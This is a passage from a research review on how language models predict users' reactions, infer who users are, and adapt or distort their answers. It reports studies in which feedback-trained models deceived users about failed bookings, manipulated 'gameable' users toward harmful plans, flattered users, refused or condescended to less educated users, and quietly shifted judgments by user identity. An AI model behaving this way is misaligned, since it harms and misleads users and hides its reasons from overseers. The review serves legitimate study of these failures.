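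Real users' thoughts are harder to infer than Sally's. For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. One person's request for help preparing for a trip looked routine, but the note showed that they were an inexperienced and anxious traveller. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to infer the notes from the conversation. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap with the real note and 3 means partial overlap, they averaged 2.93 for the reasons and 2.54 for the reactions. They scored lower on the reactions even though, for those, they could usually also see the user's next message.

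### Letting the model write the user's next message

To test whether models forecast the user's next turn, Shekkizhar and colleagues had each model answer a question and then continue writing under the heading that normally introduces the user. A second model judged whether the result was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation. The judge agreed with human annotators, who did not know its verdicts, in about 90 percent of cases.

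The outcome depends on the sampling temperature T, which makes the probability of each next token t proportional to p(t)^(1/T). At T = 0 the model always writes its most probable token, and at T = 1 it draws tokens according to its own probabilities. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran both settings on all eight sizes of Qwen3.5, using school maths problems and a test of following detailed instructions.

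| Weights (billions) | Maths problems solved | Genuine follow-ups, maths, T = 0 | Genuine follow-ups, maths, T = 1 | Genuine follow-ups, instructions, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 21.7% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| 27 | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 30.7% |
| 35 | 95.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 13.3% |
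| 122 | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 25.3% |
| 397 | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

Accuracy rises steadily with model size, but the follow-up rate does not. The smallest model gets most of the maths wrong, yet it reacts to its own answers more often than five of the seven larger models.

The 22 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model is a better measure of its forecast than the zero, because a forecast is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible messages, and sampling at T = 1 follows those probabilities. The single most likely message can be quite unlike a typical one. A word-for-word repeat of the question can be the most likely message even if a reaction to the answer is more likely overall, because the probability of a reaction is divided among many possible messages.

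A high follow-up rate would not necessarily mean a good forecast either. Jin and colleagues report that over 60 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT logs, consist of one message and one reply. Someone who has just got the right answer to a sum will often close the window, and an accurate forecast would reflect that. The judge counts an empty message or a new question on another subject as a failure, though real users send such messages. At T = 0, the Qwen models most often copied out the original question (78.5 percent of all cases), which is a poor forecast of nearly any user.

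Other models failed differently. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models mostly continued in the assistant's voice, and GLM-4.7 tended to write plans for an answer. Both families responded when Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the last quarter of the assistant's reply. GLM-4.7's follow-up rate on the maths problems rose from 1 to 55 percent, with messages such as requests to complete the answer, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed at zero.

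Training on longer conversations also raised the follow-up rate. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with a recipe from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which scores a reply by how well the rest of a simulated conversation goes. Training the model to imitate good replies raised its follow-up rate on the instruction test from 1 to 48 percent but lowered its maths accuracy from 62.9 to 40.3 percent. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to only 10 percent but preserved accuracy. Neither version was trained to write the user's messages, which suggests that learning to reply well over several turns also teaches something about the other speaker. But the model may have learned only that conversations continue after the first answer, which training on single questions and replies might not have taught it.

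### What a failed user turn leaves open

When a model copies the question, it may have no forecast of the user, or it may have one that does not appear in what it writes under the user's heading. Several results favour the second explanation, at least in part. Before extra training, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote genuine follow-ups in 36.7 percent of cases when continuing real conversations about health, compared with 2 percent or less on the test questions. The same weights can therefore produce a plausible user turn when the context looks like a conversation.

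Models can also forecast the user's next message when asked, though not well. Jin and colleagues gave the three strong models conversations from their collection and asked them to predict what the user would say next. The predictions scored 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real message, and 30.6 when the models could also read the user's private notes. The best achievable score is unknown, since even close friends could not guess most messages exactly. The gain from the notes shows that the next message depends partly on thoughts the user has not expressed in the conversation.

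It is unclear how much ordinary chat training damages a model's ability to predict the user's next turn. *Flipping the Dialogue* measures how well models predict real users' words by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The chat version of Llama 3 8B predicted messages from WildChat better than the base version, with a perplexity of 26 compared with 98, perhaps because it had been trained on the chat format. A copy trained on 344,000 real conversations to write the user's side reached 5.6, and this training worked better when it started from the base model than from the chat model. *Flipping the Dialogue* also reports that models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users, because they wrote cooperative, well-organized messages that few people would type.

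None of this directly shows whether a model forecasts the user's next turn while it is still answering. A model that writes a convincing user turn may have worked it out only when the heading changed to the user's. Conversely, as Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge, a model could represent what comes next and never express it as a user message. Testing for a forecast requires reading the activations during the reply. *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) sets up such a test for speech models, training probes on activations from one moment to predict the other speaker's coming change of turn. A version for text would read the activations in the middle of the assistant's answer and predict whether the person will object, ask for more or leave. As with user attributes, the probe would have to outperform a word counter, and editing the predicted reaction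 would have to change the rest of the answer.

### Choosing replies by simulated reactions

Some systems forecast by design, so researchers can measure what the forecasts contribute. The counselling system in *Know You Before You Speak* uses its predictions to choose moves that should reduce its uncertainty about the client and lead to the intended reactions. Using Qwen3 8B, it brought 75.9 percent of simulated clients to the stage of preparing to change a habit, compared with 52 percent for the best rival. When its planning did not use the forecasts, the figure was 62.1 percent. These percentages fit a test of 29 clients, in which case using the forecasts made a difference of four clients. The judge, another language model, also rated the system above the human counsellors, which is a reason to doubt its ratings.

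Wu and colleagues move the forecast into training. Let c be the conversation so far, r a reply, f a possible continuation over the next few turns, and g the goal that the user has in mind. The reward for the reply is

Σ_f P(f | c, r) · R(c, r, f, g)

This has the same form as choice by forecast, but it forecasts several future turns instead of one message. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user to generate those turns. The reward R increases when the goal is reached, decreases with length and includes a score for interactivity. Asking what tone an article should have can therefore score higher than writing a conclusion straight away, because the question leads to a better result two turns later.

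Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, and in simulated conversations it solved 16.5 percent of hard maths problems, up from 11 percent. When prompted to ask more questions, the untrained model solved 12.5 percent and sometimes asked unnecessary ones. In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time taken by 10.4 percent, so at least some of the benefit carried over from simulated users to real ones.

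No simulator runs when Wu and colleagues' model talks to a real person. The trained model may have learned to anticipate reactions, or it may have learned only that asking questions early tends to help, like the template in the recursion example. The follow-up rates of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model are slight evidence of anticipation. A model that merely asks more questions would still be non-predictive under the working definition.

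Training of this kind also depends on how closely its simulated users resemble people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two and found that simulated users flattered the assistant far more, from their first response onwards. In conversations with people, flattery from either side predicted more from the other in the next turn, whereas with simulated users, the model flattered less after the user flattered more. A model trained with such users would learn something false about how its replies affect people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tries to improve simulators by also training them to rate each reply from the user's point of view.

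### Training on users' own reactions

Companies can train on what real users do instead of on simulations. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a live chat product whose developers trained models to predict whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the developers' existing measure of quality, but they failed as a direct training target. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end, when the assistant is saying thank you and good night, so the predictor rewarded flattery. Users rarely approve of a clarifying question, so it scored long answers higher, which is nearly the opposite of what Wu and colleagues' reward encouraged. The developers kept the predictions only as one score among several for ranking candidate replies. Recommender systems make more use of such predictions. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement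 Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a predictor estimates how the same person would react to each of several items, and the recommender learns from those estimates without showing anyone the items.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up feedback from simulated users. In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful plans, such as taking drugs, when users wanted encouragement. In a booking setting, it learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

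They then made most of the therapy users respond well to honest advice and only a few "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement would win their approval. Short descriptions of the users made the gameable ones seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else.

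Training for reward favours recognizing gameable users, however few they are. Suppose that encouragement earns +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, and that honest advice earns 0. A model that cannot tell the users apart would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 by encouraging everybody, so it does better with honest advice. A model that can tell them apart encourages only the gameable 2 percent, gives everyone else honest advice, and averages +0.02. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters provide less of this incentive, because the model normally knows nothing about the rater, whereas a user's messages and saved history give it information about the person who will give the thumbs-up.

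Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem, showing no difference between the model trained with 2 percent gameable users and the original. Mixing in safety training data, up to three quarters of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. When a second model screened out bad examples in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk people out of making the trip.

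A follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), examines what training does when the users' types are hidden. When traits were visible, the model targeted users much as it did in the work of Williams and colleagues. When they were hidden, it became more willing to side with everyone. It could still distinguish users who were at fault in a dispute from those who were not, but it needed less reason to endorse them, even when they had asked for the opposite. In the calculation above, this happens if the other users barely mind being encouraged. If encouragement loses only 0.01 with each of them, encouraging everyone averages 0.02 − 0.0098, slightly better than honest advice.

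Both studies used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. But the same incentive would exist outside the simulations as long as some real people reward a chatbot for encouraging them.

The targeting doesn't necessarily involve a forecast. The therapy conversations lasted a single exchange, so the model never had to deal with a reaction, and a learned link from "sounds gullible" to "encourage" would be enough. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad, it often wrote about manipulating the user for the user's own good, which sounds like planning for a reaction but may not reflect what produced the reply. A better test would describe a user with a weakness that never came up in training, such as a taste for being contradicted, and check whether the model adapts. It should do so only if it forecasts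 reactions rather than relying on the learned link.

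## What the model's picture of the user changes in its answers

Someone who writes "colour" and asks what a bicycle costs probably wants the price in pounds, and a young child who asks why the sky is blue is better off without the word "wavelength". Choi and colleagues mention a worse case, where a model infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces their unfounded fears. In all three cases, the system infers something about the user and fits its reply to it, so the good cases must differ from the bad one in how the answer changes.

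### Which changes a user would want

One criterion is whether users would endorse the behaviour if they knew what the system had assumed about them, whether it was true, and what the answer would have been without that assumption. The cyclist would presumably be happy with pounds. A woman who learned that a chatbot had given her a shorter answer than it would have given a man probably would not be, even though it had guessed her gender correctly. An accurate inference can therefore still change an answer in a harmful way.

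The criterion has trouble with people who want something bad for them. Some of the simulated therapy users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues wanted encouragement for harmful plans, and a real person like that might still want it after hearing everything. The criterion also covers only harm to the user. Someone planning to poison someone else would not endorse the chatbot's suspicion, even though it would be justified.

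*Who's Asking? Evaluating LLM Robustness to Inquiry Personas in Factual Question Answering* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes the narrower rule that a system may adapt an answer's phrasing and complexity to the user but should keep the facts the same. This rule is easier to test because researchers can ask a model the same question on behalf of many people and compare the answers. It gives no guidance on film recommendations or career advice, where no single answer is correct.

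### When the model recognizes the person

Models can change their answers for particular individuals even when the task has nothing to do with them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User awareness in frontier models*, studied this mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude Code includes the user's account e-mail address in the model's input and can keep a memory file about the user. The researchers filled in both for 280 identities, and each memory file gave a name and an employer or job.

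Seventy of the identities were prominent people in AI, and the researchers deliberately included many who work on safety. Another 70 were invented people with ordinary names and the same employers. A third group consisted of 70 celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes. The baseline was 70 invented members of the general US population.

Each identity got the same 100 or so items in each of four tasks. In the first, Claude chose what it would do in a dilemma, such as whether to give a food-bank voucher to a starving person who was not on the list, and then said how confident it was that it would act that way. In the second, it estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question without attempting it. In the third, it graded replies out of 10, and in the fourth, it answered requests that sounded harmful but might have a legitimate purpose.

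With the prominent AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. Its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. These differences are too small to notice in a conversation, but they are very unlikely to be due to chance, because each average combines thousands of answers. Claude's confidence barely changed with celebrities from outside AI, so fame alone does not explain the effect. The unknown people with AI employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, which suggests Claude responded partly to the employer and partly to the name.

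A few people had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own stated action fell by 5.0 points. Ordinary users also differ a little from one another, and the researchers estimate that chance contributes 0.45 points to the spread among them and lasting differences 0.44. The standard deviation is therefore

√(0.45² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.63

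and Askell's shift is about eight times as large.

The results on suspicion are less secure. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests with suspicion than an ordinary user's, and 14 points more likely to be suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender's. But the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 3 points here, so Askell's shift is only two and a half standard deviations, and a ranking of 280 identities will contain some shifts of that size by chance. Askell's shift also varied with the e-mail address, from 11 points with one she had published to 3.3 with one the researchers made up from her name and employer. Claude refused prominent people in AI about as often as anyone else. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that any of these people had sought special treatment, and they think the treatment almost certainly arose by accident in training.

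Claude's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the user. A second model read the reasoning in 14,066 trials, taken from the identities with the most extreme shifts, and found a reference to the user's identity in 118 of them (0.84 percent). The researchers had only summaries of the reasoning for these Claude models, so the true figure may be higher. When they switched reasoning off, the shift in confidence for prominent AI people kept about 80 percent of its size, so most of it does not depend on written reasoning. Reasoning mattered more when the memory file stated a person's expertise. When the file said that an unknown Anthropic employee tested Claude for misbehaviour, confidence fell by 3.8 points with reasoning and 1.7 without it.

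The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 models, and statistically significantly lower in 16. Grades were lower in 21 or 22, depending on how the researchers presented the reply for grading. No model showed a significant shift in the opposite direction. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning (GLM-4.6 did so in 64 percent of cases), while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63 percent, was an exception among recent models.

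The direction of the average shifts in confidence and grading is robust, but the ranking of individuals is not. A full repeat with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2 produced shifts in confidence about as large as Claude's. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had the largest overall effect, followed by "Angel Diaz", an invented person with an address at the safety organisation Redwood Research, while Askell came 45th. Differences in suspicion between individuals were no longer significant. In small pilot tests, the researchers also found no effect on several tasks with fairly clear right answers.

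It is less clear that Claude's picture of the user causes these shifts. The memory file gave Askell's name and employer but not her work on Claude's character, so any effect of that work would depend on what Claude had learned about her in training. But her name may instead lead Claude to continue in the style of texts that doubt what AI systems report about themselves. An experiment could separate the two explanations by naming Askell as the author of a document in the working folder while an unknown person asks the questions. If Claude's confidence fell just as much, the cause would be the topic her name suggests, not information about the user.

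### Hobbies, names and stated identities

Most users aren't famous, so a model has to rely on what they mention. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández found that their probes' readings shifted when users mentioned stereotyped foods and hobbies, and they also examined what the models then told those users. Some of the shifts were large. After six rounds of conversation about things that research links with Asian people, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero.

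The answers changed less. When the user asked directly "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 percent of the time. The assumption showed up in answers to indirect requests. After one such conversation, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", and it described Korean street food and K-pop. A user who checked the chatbot's assumptions by asking directly would therefore get a misleadingly reassuring answer.

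Stating an identity helped the models picture the user correctly, but later topics could still mislead them. If the later conversation was neutral, the probe on Llama still read the stated group more than 90 percent of the time after six rounds. If the later topics suggested a different group, Llama's probe read the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations. Gemma did worse, and for non-binary users, white users and anyone with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe read the stereotyped group 56 to 74 percent of the time and the stated group only 24 to 39 percent. Gemma was also the only model whose answers to indirect questions consistently followed the stereotype, naming the gender it suggested in a further 8 to 26 percent of answers.

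Steering towards the stated group corrected much of this, but steering towards "no information" did not stop the models from guessing about users who had stated nothing. The models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often.

These conversations were templates full of stereotypes, and other ways of conveying identity give different results. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of telling a model about a user's age, gender or race. Four gave a typical name or stated the attribute outright, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two supplied an earlier conversation, either a real person's or one written by a language model. Seven models then answered 1,666 questions on topics such as salaries, medical symptoms, legal problems and personal disputes.

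The researchers tested 24 combinations of task and attribute for significant differences between groups. A name in the system prompt produced differences in 1 of the 24, while stating the attribute in the user's message produced them in 20. Real conversation histories, the most natural cue, produced them in 9. Another cue led to exactly the same differences in only 2 of those 9.

The direction of the bias could even reverse depending on the cue. In judging who was at fault in personal disputes, and in writing about political issues, the models often scored lower for white users and higher for Black users when the cue was a conversation history, and did the opposite when users stated their race. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the users stated their age. The amount of bias a study found would also depend on the cue it tested, from widespread bias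 with stated identities to almost none with names in the system prompt.

Weeber and colleagues conclude that models do not appear to connect a user's conversation history, or even their name, to what the models associate with an explicit description such as "I am a woman". The researchers think a model may take an explicit description as a request for a tailored answer. The evidence from histories is weak because each group was represented by only five conversations, and the researchers did not control their topics. Differences between groups might therefore reflect differences in topic, as they largely did for salary advice in the 2026 study of conversation topics.

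Refusals also depend on the cue. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), two open models refused more often when users said they were Black, and less often when the wording of the request only suggested it.

### Worse answers for some users

Factual questions can show whether a model gives some users worse answers, rather than just different ones, as it might when recommending films. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short descriptions of a user before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did worse on the misconception questions when the user was described as having little education or not being a native English speaker, and worst when the user was described as both. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost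 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when it had no description. One refusal included the claim that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

Claude withheld answers from some users even though it answered the same questions correctly for others. About 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. A fully informed user would be unlikely to endorse this treatment. But language models wrote most of the user descriptions, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect.

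These models are now old, and later ones improved considerably. Akpinar and colleagues ran a similar test on two versions of Claude Sonnet. They described the person asking either as someone with no connection to the question, such as a shipbroker asking about a medical pioneer, or as someone gullible, such as a reader who believes anything on Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of factual questions.

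| Questions | Model | No description | Unrelated person | Gullible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6 | 60.0 | 49.4 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.2 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.5 | 31.4 | 14.5 |
| Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 44.1 | 41.4 |

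The newer model no longer lost accuracy on trivia, but it still gave a gullible person less than half as many correct answers on obscure facts. The models had been instructed to be objective and accurate. An unrelated description changed the newer model's accuracy on obscure facts by 22 percent without that instruction and by 0.3 percent with it.

Many of the lost answers were refusals rather than false statements. When Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was correct, the most common pattern was a model claiming not to know something it had answered before. One model refused to tell a "skilled safecracker" which country calls its parliament the Vouli, because it would not help with breaking into safes. The refusal depends on an absurd inference about what the person wants.

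Results from 2026 are milder. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) asked five open models 50 harmless medical questions, either anonymously or as a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Stating any of these identities made the answers about 45 percent longer. On separate safety questions, claiming to be an expert did not reduce the warnings. Patients and physicians both got longer answers, which fits the suggestion by Weeber and colleagues that models treat a stated identity as a request for a tailored answer. A model that adapted to the particular reader would have little reason to write more for both. Length is a poor guide to quality, though, and the study did not score how complete these answers were.

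Models can give worse answers to users who write less fluently, even if those users don't describe themselves. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens took real requests for writing help, many of them in Chinese, and had a language model translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of fluency. They scored each request from 1 to 4 on aspects such as organization, vocabulary and spelling, and had 34 open models answer 5,000 of the translations. A language model with access to a good translation of the original request then rated the answers out of 5. Each extra point on one aspect of fluency raised the rating by 0.04 to 0.14. If the effect is linear, going from 1 to 4 on one aspect adds 0.12 to 0.42. By comparison, making a model ten times larger adds about 0.21.

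The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but they tended to match a request's organization and vocabulary. A person who asks for help with a letter because their English is poor therefore gets a somewhat poorer letter. Learning to predict text would encourage this, because well-organized passages tend to continue that way, and it can happen without the model inferring that the writer is foreign. A clumsy request may also be harder to understand. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, the benefit of good organization almost disappeared and better grammar went with slightly worse answers, although richer content, vocabulary and correct spelling still helped. The size of the gap is uncertain because the ratings came from a model whose scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55).

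### Agreeing with the user

Models also adapt to users by telling them what they already think. Poole-Dayan and colleagues review experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which models copied users' mistakes, repeated their political opinions, and apologized for correct answers when users questioned them. In one 2022 experiment, models endorsed common misconceptions more often when users described themselves as very uneducated.

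Only the last of these requires the model to infer something about the user. When a user writes "I think the answer is 12", a model that agrees is using a belief the user stated. A model that gives the uneducated user a popular misconception has to infer that the user believes it, or would at least accept it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible, because raters who know little about a subject tend to prefer answers that confirm what they believe. But the model could learn to mislead uneducated users in particular only if it could identify such raters from their messages, and Williams and colleagues noted that a model normally has no information about its paid raters.

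More recent results show that models do not always go along with what a user seems to believe. Claude 3 Sonnet often lectured gullible users about critical thinking instead of answering them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this much less. In the experiments by Weeber and colleagues, a user's age, gender or race seldom changed the political content of the answers, with significant differences in only 3 of 18 combinations on each of the two political tasks. One exception was that the models gave non-binary users more liberal answers than other users in some conditions, agreeing with an opinion that the non-binary users had not expressed.

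How much a model agrees with a user also depends on its assumptions about what the user wants from the conversation. In the 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues, steering a model's assumption that the user was seeking validation changed how much it flattered them. The criterion of the fully informed user would allow some agreement, since some people want support and not a verdict, but it would forbid agreement that depends on the user not knowing the reason for it. Someone who learned that a chatbot had praised their business plan only because they sounded hopeful would probably no longer value the praise.

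### Stored profiles and memory

In all these experiments, the model's picture of the user came from text it received at the time. Many products now also save notes between conversations, so they combine an explicit profile, like those in older software, with whatever the network infers. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, distinguish such notes, which they call memory, from a user model. A saved note that somebody is vegetarian becomes part of the user model only when the system uses it, for example to choose a restaurant.

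They write S for everything the system retains about the user and C(S, q) for the part it assembles for a request q, in slightly simplified notation. The system's visible behaviour o then follows

p(o | q, C(S, q))

The retained information may be a list of sentences, a set of fields or a string of numbers that only the model can use. Google and Amazon sell services that create and store this information for other companies' assistants.

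A profile written in sentences has an advantage over activations because the user can read and correct it, but reading it does not show how it will affect the model's answers. The entries that Zhong and colleagues put in memory were single lines containing a name, an e-mail address, an employer and a link to a longer file that Claude never opened. Someone inspecting that line would have found nothing to object to. When the entry contained only the e-mail address, the same pattern appeared, though the drop in confidence on GLM-5.2 was about half as large.

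Stored information about users can also leak through the choices a system makes. Li and colleagues consider an assistant that deals with other people for its owner, such as one that arranges a restaurant booking with the owner's coworkers. An outsider dealing with the assistant cannot see the owner's profile but can notice that it keeps choosing vegetarian food when nobody asked for it. The researchers automated this inference, giving an outsider up to 16 ordinary follow-up requests and keeping only the conclusions that several choices supported and none contradicted.

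The method scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of its conclusions were right with how much of the profile they covered. The best earlier method scored 0.10. On three commercial memory services, the scores were 0.50 and 0.18, but that test used only 20 facts about invented users on each service, all of which the service was known to have kept. Filtering the assistant's replies still let much of the information through. Stricter controls reduced the leak but made the assistant less useful to its owner.

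That trade-off is hard to avoid, since information that never affects a choice cannot help the user either. It also shows that these stored profiles affect what the assistants do, which is harder to establish for a picture of the user inside a network. The outsider looks for what Choi and colleagues call a revealed belief, and when the profile is stored, researchers can open the file and check whether that belief is there.

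## Helping someone by inferring their goal, and without inferring it

A saved note that somebody is vegetarian helps an assistant book a restaurant because it narrows down what that person wants. Most formal research on helpful machines concentrates on working out a person's goal and acting on it. A smaller body of work leaves the goal out and tries to give people more control over what happens next, whatever they want. Such a system still has to estimate something about people, and that estimate may amount to a prediction about the user, so this approach may not be collaboration without prediction.

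### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes help as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Later work calls this model an assistance game.

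A robot can share a person's reward without having human desires. If it watches that person make coffee every morning, it can learn that they want coffee, and from then on it earns reward when they get some.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items of office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. If the human ignored the robot, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected people to act as if they were alone would conclude only that θ is above 0.5. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, its average estimate would be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, their own items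 are worth 0.04 less, but the robot takes them to be indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

This works only because the human anticipates what the robot will conclude and the robot has some idea of how people choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its probabilities for θ, the person's goal. So in principle it needs no record of the person's age or mood, except as evidence about their goal. But to revise those probabilities, it must assume how a person with each goal would behave, p(action | θ). When it plans more than one step ahead, it uses the same assumption to predict what the person will do.

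### When to ask

Suppose a robot in a kitchen can make a person tea or coffee, and both are equally likely to be what they want. The person switches on the kettle, which they would do with probability 0.8 if they wanted tea and 0.3 if they wanted (instant) coffee. By Bayes' rule,

P(tea | kettle) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Suppose the right drink scores +1, the wrong one scores −1, and asking subtracts 0.2. Making tea at once scores 0.73 − 0.27 ≈ 0.45 on average. Asking first scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the robot should ask.

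If p is the probability of tea, acting is worth 2p − 1, which exceeds the 0.8 that asking is worth only when p is above 0.9. Each independent clue as strong as the kettle multiplies the odds of tea by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. After two clues, the probability is 0.88 and acting is worth 0.75. After three, the probability is 0.95 and acting is worth 0.90. The robot should therefore act without asking only after three clues.

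M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general formula for the value of a question a after a conversation h:

V(a | h) = E_o [ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

Here o is the answer, y is what the assistant then produces, and U(y) is how much the user values it. In the kitchen example, V is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, well above the cost of 0.2.

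To average over o, the robot forecasts the user's answer, giving "tea" probability 0.73 and "coffee" 0.27. The calculation also assumes that the answer will be right. If the answer matched what the person wanted only with probability q, asking would be worth 2q − 1 − 0.2, which is less than 0.45 once q falls below about 0.83. People do give such answers, such as when they have not decided or say "whatever's easiest" out of politeness. A system can ask questions without forecasting, for example by following a rule to ask whenever a request is ambiguous. But it needs an expectation about the reply to work out whether a question is worth the user's time.

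Making tea at once can be better than asking if the person can send it back. If having to replace the tea lowers the value by 0.5, making it at once is worth 1 − 0.27 × 0.5 ≈ 0.86, which is more than asking is worth. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system for language models that takes corrections into account. REVOIR keeps several guesses about what the user means, written in ordinary language and weighted by how well they fit the conversation. To value a question, it picks a guess, simulates how a user with that intention would answer, revises the weights, and scores the best action it could then take. It uses the same method to value acting first and being corrected.

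In a simulated household where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer to an ambiguous question, REVOIR asked for clarification less often, while the other methods asked more often. Language models simulated all of these users, and REVOIR's user model was also a language model, so real people may be harder for it to simulate.

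M R and colleagues instead trained a model, Qwen3 8B, to ask good questions so that it would not have to calculate their value each time. They hid some of the details in descriptions of photographs, had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description, and rewarded it for the share of hidden details it recovered. When the model could ask one question for each hidden detail, training raised this share from 27.7 percent to 78.2 percent. When it could not ask anything, the share was 14.8 percent before training and 13.6 percent after, so the model had become better at asking questions but not at guessing. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped them match a target image more closely with fewer questions and in less time.

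The trained model may have learned which details image requests tend to leave out and which of them matter most, without forecasting anyone's answers, much like the template for students' questions in the recursion example. Training with simulated users who ran out of patience did not help with impatient users either. The model trained that way recovered 65.9 percent of the hidden details from them, compared with 69.1 percent for the model trained with patient users.

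### Building a house with a partner

For years, assistance games involved about ten possible goals on a small grid. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) cut the computation needed to solve these games by an exponential factor and removed the requirement that the human act rationally. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) uses a much larger game, based on Minecraft, in which a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows more than 10^400 different houses. Each correct change to a block earns +1 and each incorrect one −1.

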